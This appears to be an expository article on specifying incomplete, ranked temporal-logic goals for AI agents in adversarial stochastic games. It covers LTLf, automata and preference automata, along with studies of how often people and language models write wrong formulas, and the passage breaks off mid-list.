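# Temporal-logic preference specifications for AI agents in adversarial stochastic games

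## Games, temporal goals and incomplete preferences

A temporal-logic preference specification formally describes what a principal wants from an AI agent whose task unfolds over time. The principal is the person or organisation whose preferences the agent should serve. The principal writes goals such as "deliver parcel 1 and avoid capture" as formulas of a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens when. The principal then ranks the formulas and may leave some pairs unranked. An algorithm uses this ranking and a model of the task to look for a way of acting that respects the ranking even though an opponent works against the agent and chance affects the outcome.

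Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2025) posed the problem in this form in *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*, which appeared in the AI alignment track of AAAI 2025, a large general AI conference. Researchers had already studied incomplete preferences for an agent that faces only chance, and strict priority orders for an agent that also faces an opponent. As far as Kulkarni and colleagues knew, nobody had studied incomplete preferences for an agent that faces both.

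Such an agent can fail its principal in two ways. Its behavior may not match the formulas, or the formulas may not match what the principal wants. If the model of the task is accurate, a proof can show whether the behavior matches the formulas. It can't show whether the formulas match what the principal wants, because the principal's wishes enter the mathematics only as formulas.

### A courier and an interceptor

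A stochastic game has a set of states, a set of moves for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state once the players have moved. In Kulkarni and colleagues' version, both players choose their moves at the same time. Their example is a delivery drone on a five-by-five grid with a hostile second drone, but a smaller game is enough to show the ideas.

A courier robot starts at a depot with two parcels, one for door 1 and one for door 2. At each step it can stay where it is or try to move between the depot and a door, but it cannot move directly from one door to the other. A move fails with probability 0.2, leaving the courier where it was. An interceptor starts three steps down the road from door 2. At each step it either advances one step or stays where it is, and its moves never fail. It cannot enter the depot or the courtyard around door 1. If both are at door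 2, the interceptor captures the courier and the play ends. Otherwise the play ends when the courier stops. A state records the courier's place and the interceptor's distance from door 2, so there are 3 × 4 = 12 states.

The formulas do not mention these states directly. They mention basic facts, and a labelling function assigns to each state the facts that are true in it. In the courier game, d1 is true when the courier stands at door 1, d2 is true when it stands at door 2 without the interceptor, and c is true when the interceptor has captured it. A trace is the sequence of facts that a play produces. Here is one play with its trace:

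| Step | Courier | Interceptor's distance from door 2 | Facts true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | depot | 3 | none |
| 1 | door 2 | 2 | d2 |
| 2 | depot | 1 | none |
| 3 | depot (move to door 1 failed) | 0 | none |
| 4 | door 1 | 0 | d1 |

Choosing a labelling function already involves a judgment about what counts as success. Here d1 means that the courier is at door 1, which is slightly different from the customer having the parcel, and no formula built from d1 can distinguish the two.

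A strategy, which many papers call a "policy", is a rule that gives a player's move, possibly a random one, after every history of the play. The play has to end because the goals concern finite traces. Kulkarni and colleagues admit only strategies that stop on every possible play. Read literally, this excludes a courier that retries a failing move until it succeeds, since the move might fail forever. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024), which studies agents that face chance but no opponent, requires only that the play end with probability one. The courier game follows this looser rule.

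### Formulas about finite traces

The language for the goals is LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out in 2013 the version now in use. A formula is a basic fact, or it combines smaller formulas with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and two temporal operators, "next" (X) and "until" (U). The meaning of the temporal operators at step i of a trace is as follows:

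- X φ is true if step i is not the last one and φ is true at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ is true if ψ is true at some step j, with j equal to i or later, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j.

Two abbreviations are especially common in practice. "Eventually φ", written F φ, stands for true U φ and means that φ holds now or at some later step. "Always φ", written G φ, stands for ¬F ¬φ and means that φ holds from now to the end of the trace. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0.

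The formula F d1 ∧ G ¬c requires delivery of parcel 1 without capture. On the trace in the table, d1 is true at step 4 and c is never true, so the trace satisfies the formula. The formula (¬d2) U d1 requires parcel 1 to arrive before parcel 2. Since d1 is true only at step 4, d2 would have to be false at steps 0 to 3. But d2 is true at step 1, so the trace does not satisfy this formula.

Formulas can mean something different when the trace is finite. At the last step, every formula that begins with "next" is false, even "next, true". De Giacomo and Vardi point out that "always eventually φ", which in the older logic of infinite traces means that φ keeps recurring, requires only that φ hold at the last step of a finite trace. A principal who wrote it to make a patrol robot return home regularly would get a robot that has to be home only at the end. Specialists also make mistakes, as when De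 Giacomo and Vardi's informal explanation of "until" swaps its two halves, although their formal definition is right.

### Turning a formula into a machine with memory

A state of the courier game does not record the past. When the courier is at the depot and the interceptor is at door 2, parcel 1 may or may not have reached its door, and the best next move depends on whether it has. Attaching a small memory to the state solves this by recording exactly the history needed to evaluate the formula.

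For every LTLf formula there is a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it. The automaton starts in an initial state, moves between states as it reads the facts at each step, and accepts the trace if it ends in one of its accepting states. One way to build it is formula progression, the method in *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024). Each automaton state is then the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy, and logically equivalent formulas share a state.

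For F d1 ∧ G ¬c this gives three states. The automaton starts in "open", where the whole formula must still be satisfied. Reading d1 moves it to "done", the accepting state, where only G ¬c remains. Reading c in either state moves it to "lost", where it stays. On the trace in the table, it remains in "open" through step 3 and ends in "done".

An automaton can have far more than three states. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula (as 2 raised to a power that is itself exponential), a bound that *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) uses in its complexity analysis. Rankings of formulas can be represented by a related machine, the preference automaton, whose states are labelled with places in the ranking instead of accept or reject.

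Each state of the product game is a pair (s, q) of a game state s and an automaton state q. When the players move from s, the next state s′ is drawn with the same probability as in the original game, and the automaton updates q based on the facts at s′. The courier game has 12 states and the automaton has 3, so the product has at most 36. The ambiguous depot state splits into states for "open" and "done".

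Because the automaton is deterministic, each play of the original game corresponds to exactly one play of the product, and strategies translate in both directions. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) states this correspondence for turn-based games and the infinite-trace logic, and adds that the probability of satisfying the formula is the same in both games. In the product, whether a play satisfies the formula depends on which states the players reach instead of on the whole history.

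### Winning with probability one

Suppose the principal asks only for parcel 1 without capture. The interceptor cannot reach the depot or door 1, so the courier can keep trying. The probability that it has still not arrived after n attempts is 0.2ⁿ, which tends to zero, so it arrives with probability one. This is called almost-sure winning, which means that the strategy reaches its goal with probability one whatever the opponent does. It is only "almost" sure because an endless run of failures is possible, although it has probability zero.

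For parcel 2, however, the courier has only two safe attempts to reach door 2, because an interceptor that hurries gets there on the third move. At least one attempt succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and no strategy does better against an interceptor that hurries and then stays there. The satisfaction probability, the chance that the play makes the formula true under given strategies, is therefore high, but the courier has no almost-surely winning strategy for this goal.

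De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007), in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, gave the algorithm that later work uses to find almost-surely winning strategies. They note that the answer depends only on whether each transition has probability zero, one or something in between. If the courier's moves failed nine times in ten, it would still win almost surely at door 1, though it would need ten attempts on average instead of 1.25. At door 2 its guaranteed chance would fall from 0.96 to 0.19, but the result of the almost-sure test would not change, because the goal already failed it. The test is convenient for an engineer who doesn't know the failure rate precisely, but it leaves out important information for a principal who cares about the odds.

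To deliver both parcels, the courier has to visit door 2 first and get away in time. Against a hurrying interceptor, it arrives on the first move with probability 0.8 and then has two chances to leave, or it arrives on the second with probability 0.16 and has one. It escapes and delivers both parcels with probability 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.16 × 0.8 = 0.896. With probability 0.064 the interceptor captures it, and with probability 0.04 it never reaches door 2 and delivers only parcel 1. An almost-sure criterion favours a courier that ignores parcel 2, although many principals would accept the risk of trying to deliver both.

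Simultaneous moves add another complication because a player may need to randomize, and even then may only be able to get arbitrarily close to winning with certainty. De Alfaro and colleagues illustrate this with two snowball games. In the first, a thrower aims at the left or right window while the target picks a window to stand behind. The target can dodge any fixed sequence of throws, but a thrower who chooses by coin toss hits with probability one half in each round, and so eventually hits with probability one. In the second, a player hiding behind a hill wants to run home past an opponent who has a single snowball. If the player runs in each round with a small probability p, the chance of getting home is at least 1 − p. Choosing a smaller p brings this bound as close to one as the player likes, but no strategy guarantees getting home with probability exactly one. They call this limit-sure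 winning, and an algorithm that looks for almost-sure strategies, which win with probability one, will report failure in this game.

### Rankings with gaps

With several goals, the principal also needs a ranking. This is usually a preorder, a relation "at least as good as" that is reflexive (every outcome is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C). *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations* (Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues, 2026) drops both requirements. In one of its examples, a lone player prefers a to b and also b to a, and so has a reason to switch whatever they choose, which shows why most work keeps transitivity.

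A preorder allows four relations between two outcomes: the first is strictly better, the second is strictly better, they are equally good (each is at least as good as the other), or they are incomparable (neither is at least as good as the other). A preorder with incomparable pairs represents incomplete preferences.

"Equally good" and "not compared" look alike when an agent has to pick one of two outcomes, but they support different inferences. Suppose parcel 1 holds medicine, parcel 2 holds court papers, and the principal prefers the medicine early to the medicine late. If late medicine and the papers are equally good, transitivity implies that the principal prefers early medicine to the papers. If the principal has not compared late medicine with the papers, nothing follows about early medicine and the papers, which may also remain uncompared. An agent that treats the gap as a tie would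 therefore infer preferences that the principal never expressed. Kulkarni and colleagues warn that, in games, the same confusion can rule out meaningful Nash equilibria, sets of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes three kinds of gaps in preferences: those that reflection or further information would close in exactly one way, those that could close in several ways, and those that nothing will close because the alternatives share no common measure. The distinction matters for an agent because asking the principal helps in the first case and may be useless in the last. Rahmani and colleagues add that gaps also arise because people have to decide under time pressure and with limited information.

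Temporal goals also leave gaps in preferences, because one play can satisfy several goals. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner prefers a clean living room to a clean bedroom. If the battery lasts, the robot can clean both, but the stated preference does not rank that outcome. "Parcel 1 over parcel 2" is similarly ambiguous. It may mean that delivering parcel 1 alone is better than delivering parcel 2 alone, or that delivering both is better than delivering parcel 2 alone. On a third reading, which the encyclopedia's example of preferring a dog to a cat also allows, delivering parcel 1 alone is better than delivering both, so the courier should deliberately leave parcel 2 undelivered. Ranking mutually exclusive outcomes avoids this ambiguity, but n goals can combine in up to 2ⁿ ways, and few people will rank 16 combinations to express their preferences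 about four goals.

### Why one reward number is not enough

Most work on learning agents describes goals with a reward, a number that the agent receives at each step and whose expected total it tries to maximise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that rewards have trouble with goals that stretch over time, such as keeping a promise. The product game solves much of this problem because its states record progress towards the goal and a reward can depend on them, but it doesn't help with incomplete preferences.

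Assigning a single number to each outcome cannot represent incomplete preferences, because any two numbers are comparable and so every pair of outcomes is ranked. Equal numbers cannot stand for "not compared" either. In the example of early medicine, late medicine and the court papers, the papers would need the same number as both early and late medicine, but early medicine needs a higher number than late.

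The same restriction is explicit in reward theory. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, report that a reward depending only on the current situation can capture a preference relation if and only if the relation satisfies five axioms. The first is completeness, which requires some judgment about any pair of probability distributions over outcomes (*Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, 2022). Completeness can be defended as an ideal of rationality, though the economist Robert Aumann found it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" (quoted in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, 2021). It is less defensible as a description of people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people do have incomplete preferences.

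No single score can represent an incomplete preference, but several scores together can. With two scales, for example, A counts as at least as good as B only if it scores at least as high on both. If early medicine, late medicine and the papers score 2, 1 and 0 on the first scale and 1, 0 and 2 on the second, then early medicine is better than late medicine, and the papers are not comparable with either. The computation is hard, because an agent in a stochastic game must now balance several objectives while playing against an opponent. Kulkarni and colleagues avoid this problem by using a coarser whole-number score, the rank.

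Weights are still attractive when a principal can compare every outcome. Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, give each LTLf goal a weight between 0 and 1 and look for strategies that guarantee goals with the largest total weight, which is useful when no strategy can guarantee all the goals together. In the courier example, equal weights would make medicine alone exactly as good as papers alone, and unequal weights would rank one above the other, but the principal has agreed to neither.

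## Writing the preferences as formulas and testing that they say what was meant

To write a specification of this kind, the principal, or someone acting for them, chooses the basic facts, writes a formula for each goal, states which outcomes are better than which others, and tests the result on example traces for which the principal already knows the right answer.

Each basic fact should describe a single condition, in positive form, that is either true or false at any given step. For example, "The courier is at door 2" works. "The courier has not yet reached door 2" includes a negation and a reference to earlier steps, both of which are safer to express in the formula, where the operators have exact definitions.

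### One goal, five attempts

Suppose one outcome in the courier's ranking is "deliver only parcel 2, without capture". The formula F d2, "eventually parcel 2 arrives", is too weak to express this, because it is also true when the courier delivers both parcels. A play that delivers both would then count as "only parcel 2" as well as "both parcels", so it would have two places in the ranking.

A second attempt, F d2 ∧ ¬d1 ∧ ¬c, adds the prohibitions but omits "always". A fact outside any temporal operator refers to step 0. The courier starts at the depot, so ¬d1 and ¬c are true at step 0 of every play, and the formula is no stricter than F d2.

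A third writer thinks "keep away from door 1 until parcel 2 arrives" and puts (¬d1) U d2. The ban on door 1 lapses as soon as d2 is true, and the courier may then deliver parcel 1 as well. The fourth attempt, F d2 ∧ G ¬d1, gets the parcels right but has no clause about capture, so the courier can hand over parcel 2, wait at the door and let the interceptor catch it. The fifth, F d2 ∧ G(¬d1 ∧ ¬c), is correct. Four short plays separate it from the others:

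| Formula | Parcel 2, then back to depot | Parcel 2, then parcel 1 | Parcel 1, then parcel 2 | Parcel 2, then capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What the principal wants* | *true* | *false* | *false* | *false* |
| F d2 | true | true | true | true |
| F d2 ∧ ¬d1 ∧ ¬c | true | true | true | true |
| (¬d1) U d2 | true | true | false | true |
| F d2 ∧ G ¬d1 | true | false | false | true |
| F d2 ∧ G(¬d1 ∧ ¬c) | true | false | false | false |

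A writer would naturally try the first play, and all five formulas accept it. The mistakes show up only in plays that the principal wants to rule out.

"Until" also requires its second condition to happen at some point, so (¬d1) U d2 is false if the courier never leaves the depot. A principal who means only "if you go to door 1 at all, go to door 2 first" needs ((¬d1) U d2) ∨ G ¬d1, which logicians call a weak until.

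The principal can test the comparisons in much the same way. They look at two traces and say whether they prefer one, find them equally good, or cannot compare them, and then check that the written ranking gives the same answer.

### How often people write the wrong formula

Such mistakes are common. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, surveyed students on an applied logic course at an American university and 29 researchers who had already used linear temporal logic (LTL), the infinite-trace logic on which LTLf is based. One task was to translate English sentences about three coloured lights into formulas. The surveyed students got 47% of the translations wrong, as did a smaller group of 11 students who reasoned aloud. The researchers got 28% wrong. For translating formulas into English, the error rates were 23% for the surveyed students, 24% for the students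 who reasoned aloud and 15% for the researchers.

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". In the reading task, half of the 57 students in the main survey, and 9 of the 11 who reasoned aloud, took "until" in its weak sense at least once. Some people also wrongly believed that "red until green" requires the red light to go off when the green one comes on.

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues repeated the exercise for LTLf in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. Two classes at a British university wrote wrong formulas 21% and 25% of the time. People recruited through a research symposium on finite-trace logics did so 34% of the time, although many answered in a 15-minute slot and each saw a random selection of the questions.

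For one of the sentences, "red is on exactly once", fourteen people across the surveys wrote, in effect, F(red ∧ X G ¬red). The corresponding formula for the courier to "visit door 2 exactly once" is F(d2 ∧ X G ¬d2). It is true on a play with three separate visits, because the last visit satisfies it and nothing restricts the earlier ones. On finite traces, it can also be false when it should be true. If the play ends on the first visit to door 2, there is no next step, so the part beginning with X is false. A correct version is (¬d2) U (d2 ∧ ¬X F d2).

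People also make less visible mistakes about the end of the trace. No finite trace containing red satisfies the formula G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)), because each red step requires another red step two steps later. Seven answers missed this. The formula looks like a description of a blinking light, but an agent with it as a goal could satisfy it only by never switching the light on.

The easiest task was deciding whether a given trace satisfies a given formula. The two classes got 2% and 3% of these wrong, and the symposium group got 8% wrong. This gives some support for testing on traces, though there the principal compares the trace with what they want rather than with a formula.

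### Approving a specification someone else wrote

Many principals will never write a formula but may have to approve one. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave roughly this task to 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. The specifications used signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that adds numerical measurements and explicit time limits.

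Each participant judged 30 of 60 cases, chosen at random. Each case showed a starting position in a grid version of capture the flag and a specification that limited what the blue team could do. Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red agents, which never moved. The specification appeared as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, no plan can meet it, or some plan meets it and still loses.

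Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half the specifications in the pool were valid, meaning that they guaranteed a win, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned toward that answer, and were right more often than not on valid specifications but wrong more often than not on those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. For a principal, this error is worse than rejecting valid specifications, because it lets bad ones through.

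Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with score (rank correlation 0.28). The 13 people who were familiar with them were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The format made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English text.

Most of the participants were new to this kind of logic and all were new to the game, so practised users might do better. But the participants had an advantage over the courier's principal because their opponents stood still. Anyone judging a specification for the courier also has to consider how the interceptor might move in response.

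The same laboratory then tried to fix the problem by teaching people. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) had 55 people judge ten specifications each, this time only as valid or invalid. A control group just answered, while everyone else had to draw example paths first. Answering "valid" required three paths that met the specification and won, and answering "invalid" required one that met it and lost. Some of the people drawing paths also had software that told them whether a path met the specification.

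Overall accuracy was 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The control group scored 62%, people who drew paths without feedback 66%, and those with feedback 67%. These differences were not statistically significant. Drawing the paths roughly doubled the time people spent. Without feedback, 34% of the paths did not meet the specification they were supposed to illustrate. Even correct paths may not help much, since three winning examples don't prove that every path wins, and a person inclined to answer "valid" can find three and stop looking. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software should look for the awkward cases and show them to people.

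### Translation by language models

Another option is to state the goal in English and have a language model write the formula. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models five tries at each of 15 requirements from software documents and checked all 450 formulas by hand. Success on a single try ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2.

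The models did well when the parts of a sentence matched the operators of the logic, even in long sentences, but badly with permissions and exclusions. Under one requirement, only the person who started a call could talk, and everyone else could only listen. The models got this requirement right 27% of the time on average, and many of their formulas covered the talker or the listeners but not both. Writing "only parcel 2" as F d2 is the same mistake.

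Another requirement, which allowed a manual override except under two conditions, had a success rate of 17%. A typical wrong formula was the implication "if neither condition holds, the override is available." An implication is true whenever its "if" part is false, so this formula doesn't restrict the override in the two cases the requirement was written to exclude. Across all failures, the most common faults were omitted phrases (32 cases), badly formed basic facts (29), formulas that could be true when the requirement was violated (23) and missing temporal operators (18).

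Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, used a harder test. They generated 897 distinct formulas at random, turned them into English by fixed rules and had language models paraphrase the results. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the English back into a formula with the right meaning 68% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 63% of the time. With a few examples in the prompt, the rates were 69% and 67%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. When the abstract placeholders were replaced with coloured regions that a robot had to visit or avoid, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 48% of the time.

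These percentages probably understate what a principal would get today, because random formulas are stranger than most things a principal would ask for and developers have since released newer models. The robot test also shows that the difficulty lies in translating the tasks. The planning software found a controller for 97% of the correctly translated tasks it supported, and every one of those controllers satisfied its formula.

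Automatic checks do little to close this gap. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a translation system that constrains its output to the grammar of LTL and repairs malformed formulas. It found that 93.7% of the outputs were grammatical, and 86.2% also passed checks that some behaviours satisfy the formula and others violate it. Only 27.8% had the intended meaning. The courier's F d2 would pass all the automatic checks. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports that small open models improve considerably in both grammar and meaning when software enforces the grammar and adds similar worked examples to the prompt. This approach could suit an organisation that has to keep its requirements in-house.

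Requirements that leave their timing implicit are especially hard to translate correctly. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o, now an old model, correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. One incorrect formula required an output at the moment the system entered a mode, although the original requirement did not specify that timing. Mistakes like this are hard to notice later. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a verification tool using a wrong formula can report no violations for an unsafe plan.

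Bayat and colleagues therefore ask the user to check the formula. Their software translates it back into English by fixed rules, and the user has to confirm the sentence before the software computes a controller. This should catch a missing clause, because the user can see that the sentence mentions parcel 2 but not parcel 1. It is much less likely to catch a misread "until". The rules translate φ U ψ as "φ holds until ψ holds", and a user who has the weak sense in mind will see nothing wrong with that. Bayat and colleagues left studying the effect of the confirmation step to future work. The capture-the-flag participants judged English text no more accurately than raw formulas, which is a reason not to expect too much of this step.

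### Learning the formula from labelled traces

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, avoid showing the user any formulas. Their program shows example traces, and the user only labels each one as acceptable or not. It works as follows:

1. The user labels some starting traces, ten in most of the experiments.
2. The program lists the LTLf formulas up to a certain size that agree with all the labels, and takes one of the smallest as its hypothesis.
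3. It picks a rival formula from the list and searches for a trace on which the rival and the hypothesis disagree. If no such trace exists, the two formulas mean the same thing and it drops the rival.
4. If there is such a trace, the user labels it. The program deletes every formula that disagrees with the label. If this removes the hypothesis, the rival takes its place.
5. When no remaining rival disagrees with the hypothesis on any trace, the program moves on to larger formulas. At the size limit it returns the hypothesis.

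Each new label eliminates at least one candidate, and a correct label never eliminates the intended formula. Roy and Huang prove that if the intended formula is within the size limit, the procedure ends with that formula or an equivalent one.

In their example, a service robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else: G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)). When the program's hypothesis is G(pickup → F X deliver), which requires only that some delivery come later, it shows the user the trace pickup, pickup, deliver. The user rejects the trace, which rules out the hypothesis. The run takes 20 labels, or 16 if the user first hints that a delivery should follow a pickup.

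For the courier, the same search would find a play such as "parcel 2, then parcel 1" when the program compared F d2 with the correct formula. The user doesn't have to think of such cases, which people did badly in the capture-the-flag studies. Labelling can therefore catch a missing "always", a missing exclusion or a misread "until", if the user recognises an unacceptable play when shown one.

Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 target formulas, 16 of them in small simulated worlds such as a taxi task, where it could show only traces that were possible in that world. When it compared the hypothesis with every rival, it found a formula equivalent to the target in all 180 runs. It needed an average of 16.2 labels for unrestricted traces and 12.5 in the simulated worlds, counting labels for the starting traces. The largest targets had size 7, the same as F d2 ∧ G(¬d1 ∧ ¬c), counting each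 operator and each basic fact, negated or not, as one. These targets took 20.9 labels on average and 32 at most, and the program searched up to 5.1 million formulas. A shortcut that compared only three rivals before stopping was less reliable, and with one way of choosing the three, it missed the target in 36 of 100 runs.

Correct hints reduced the number of labels by up to 16%. Wrong hints did no harm when the program used them only to decide which rivals to try first, but they cut the success rate to between 54% and 74% when it used them to narrow the search.

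The "user" in all these experiments was a program that knew the target formula and never made a mistake. A human will sometimes mislabel a trace, and one wrong label permanently eliminates the intended formula. If a person has a 5% chance of mislabeling each trace, independently of the others, the chance of labeling 16 traces correctly is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%. Roy and Huang list human users and noisy labels as future work. They also set the size limit one above the target formula's true size, which nobody would know in practice. Raising the limit takes a lot of time and memory. At size 9, a single run generated 31 million formulas, took 70 seconds and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

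As a final check, the program can test its answer on fresh random traces. If the answer agrees with the user on all P of them, then with confidence 1 − δ it is wrong on at most a fraction ln(1/δ)/P of traces from the same source. Sixty agreements give a bound of about 5% at 95% confidence. But in the simulated worlds, 60 tests exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas, because random behavior seldom produced the traces on which they were wrong. This is more worrying in a game, because an opponent does not move at random and its best move may lead to one of those rare traces.

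Translation and labelling can also be combined. Roy and Huang describe an earlier system, by Gavran and colleagues, that generated a short list of formulas from an English description and one example trace, then asked users about behaviors that distinguished the candidates. The list could miss the intended formula, but current language models should make that less common. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, GPT 5.2 produced at least one correct formula in five tries for 93% of the requirements. A user could then identify the correct formula by labelling traces, without reading any logic.

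With either remedy, the principal still has to rank the outcomes, stating which are better and which are not comparable, because a label shows only whether a trace meets one goal. Labelling also cannot fix a poor choice of basic facts, because the user sees only the facts that the trace records.

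## Compiling a ranking of goals into an automaton

The principal states a ranking as a list of comparisons between formulas. *Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2024) uses a small language for such lists. Each entry φ ⊵ ψ means that satisfying φ is at least as good as satisfying ψ. If the list implies neither φ ⊵ ψ nor ψ ⊵ φ, the two formulas are incomparable.

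The list ranks formulas, but an agent produces traces, and one trace can satisfy several formulas. A preference automaton extends the ranking to traces. It reads a trace as the automaton for a single formula does, but it has a preorder on all its states instead of a set of accepting states. To compare two traces, one runs the automaton on each and compares the final states.

Preference languages for plans are older than this automaton. *Specifying and computing preferred plans* (Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith, 2010) proposed a logical language for preferences over how the states and actions of a plan unfold. *Probabilistic Planning with Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Fu, 2021) gave a language for agents in stochastic environments, with a planner that works within a fixed time limit. *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*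 (Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) introduced an automaton for incomplete preferences over temporal goals, and Kulkarni and Fu knew of no earlier one. *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) described a planner that used such an automaton, which the user had to supply. Rahmani and colleagues' 2024 paper added a procedure that builds the automaton from the formulas and the comparisons.

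### From formulas to ordered states

The procedure has six steps:

1. Complete the list. Every trace has to satisfy at least one formula, so if some traces satisfy none, add the formula "none of the above". Replace any two equally good formulas with a single formula that joins them by "or".
2. Build a deterministic automaton for each formula.
3. Run these automata side by side on the same trace. A state of the combined machine, called their product, is a tuple with one state from each automaton.
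4. For each tuple, list the formulas whose automata are in an accepting state. These are the formulas that a trace ending there satisfies.
5. Cross out every formula on that list for which the list also contains a strictly better one. The formulas that remain are the most preferred formulas of the state, and any two of them are incomparable.
6. Order the states. State p is at least as good as state q if every most preferred formula of p is at least as good as some most preferred formula of q.

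Two states with the same most preferred formulas are equally good. The software puts them in one node of a "preference graph", whose arrows lead from worse nodes to better ones. Rahmani and colleagues prove that the order on states always agrees with the order from applying the same rule directly to the traces.

The worked example has three formulas, F a ("eventually a"), F b ("eventually b") and ¬F a ∧ ¬F b ("neither"). The principal prefers F a to each of the other two and does not rank those two against each other. The automaton for F a has two states, "a not yet seen" and "a seen", and accepts in "a seen". The automaton for F b works the same way. The automaton for "neither" starts in its accepting state and leaves it permanently as soon as a or b occurs. Three two-state automata give eight state tuples, but only four can occur, because the states of the first two automata determine the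 state of the third.

| Seen so far | Formulas satisfied | Most preferred | Place in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| a only | F a | F a | top |
| a and b | F a, F b | F a | top, equal to "a only" |
| b only | F b | F b | below both top states, incomparable with "neither" |
| neither | ¬F a ∧ ¬F b | ¬F a ∧ ¬F b | below both top states, incomparable with "b only" |

A trace on which b occurs at step 1 and a at step 3 starts in the state "neither", moves to "b only" and ends in "a and b". Only the trace's final state determines its rank, so this trace has the top rank.

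### What overlapping goals do to the ranking

In the table, "a and b" is as good as "a only" because step 5 crosses out F b once a trace satisfies F a. For the courier, "parcel 1 over parcel 2" therefore means that it may stop after delivering parcel 1, even if it is carrying parcel 2 and the road to door 2 is clear.

Rahmani and colleagues intend this reading, but they also show how to express the other one. The principal adds the formula F a ∧ F b and ranks it above F a. By transitivity, the new formula also ranks above F b and "neither". The state "a and b" now satisfies three formulas, of which F a ∧ F b is the most preferred, so this state alone ranks highest, with "a only" directly below it. The automaton needs no new states, because the automata for F a and F b already record whether both have happened.

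More strangely, the rule can rank achieving one goal above achieving both when the principal leaves the two incomparable. Suppose the courier's principal lists F d1 and F d2 without comparing them. A trace with only parcel 1 delivered has one most preferred formula, F d1, while a trace with both delivered has two, F d1 and F d2. Under step 6, "only parcel 1" is at least as good as "both" because F d1 is at least as good as itself. "Both" is not at least as good as "only parcel 1", because that would also require F d2 to be at least as good as F d1. Delivering one parcel is therefore *strictly better* than delivering both, so a courier that followed this ranking would deliver one parcel and avoid delivering the other. Hardly any principal would want this, and the remedy is again to add F d1 ∧ F d2 and rank it above each single delivery.

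Under Kulkarni and Fu's milder 2022 rule, one trace is strictly better than another if at least one of its most preferred formulas is preferred to one of the other trace's, and none of the other trace's is preferred to any of its own. This makes "both" and "only parcel 1" incomparable, so the courier still has no reason to make the second delivery. The 2022 rule can also break transitivity, whereas Rahmani and colleagues' rule always produces a preorder. For example, if goal a is preferred to b, c is preferred to d, and no other pairs of these goals are comparable, then a trace that achieves only a is better than one that achieves b and c, which is better than one that achieves only d. But the first and last traces are incomparable.

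Overlapping goals cause a further difficulty in games. In their 2025 paper, Kulkarni and colleagues give the opponent the same formulas in reverse order. If the goals overlap, applying the six steps to the reversed list does not reverse the ranking of traces. Suppose the agent prefers F a to F b and the opponent prefers F b to F a. A play that achieves both is as good for the agent as one that achieves only a, and as good for the opponent as one that achieves only b. Both players therefore rank it among their best outcomes, although the game is supposed to be one of pure conflict.

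### A ranking without overlaps for the courier

None of these problems arises if every trace satisfies exactly one formula. Step 5 then crosses out nothing, and reversing the list does reverse the ranking of traces. The case study in Rahmani and colleagues' paper meets this condition. A robot bee pollinates a garden, and its owner distinguishes four outcomes that cannot occur together, such as "only tulips" and "tulips first, then at least one other flower".

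The courier's principal could similarly use four outcomes: both parcels, only parcel 1 and only parcel 2, each without capture, and "anything else". They prefer both parcels to either parcel alone, prefer either parcel alone to "anything else", and leave the two single deliveries incomparable. The smallest automata for the four formulas have 5, 3, 3 and 3 states, which would allow 135 tuples. Only five can occur:

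- nothing delivered
- only parcel 1 delivered
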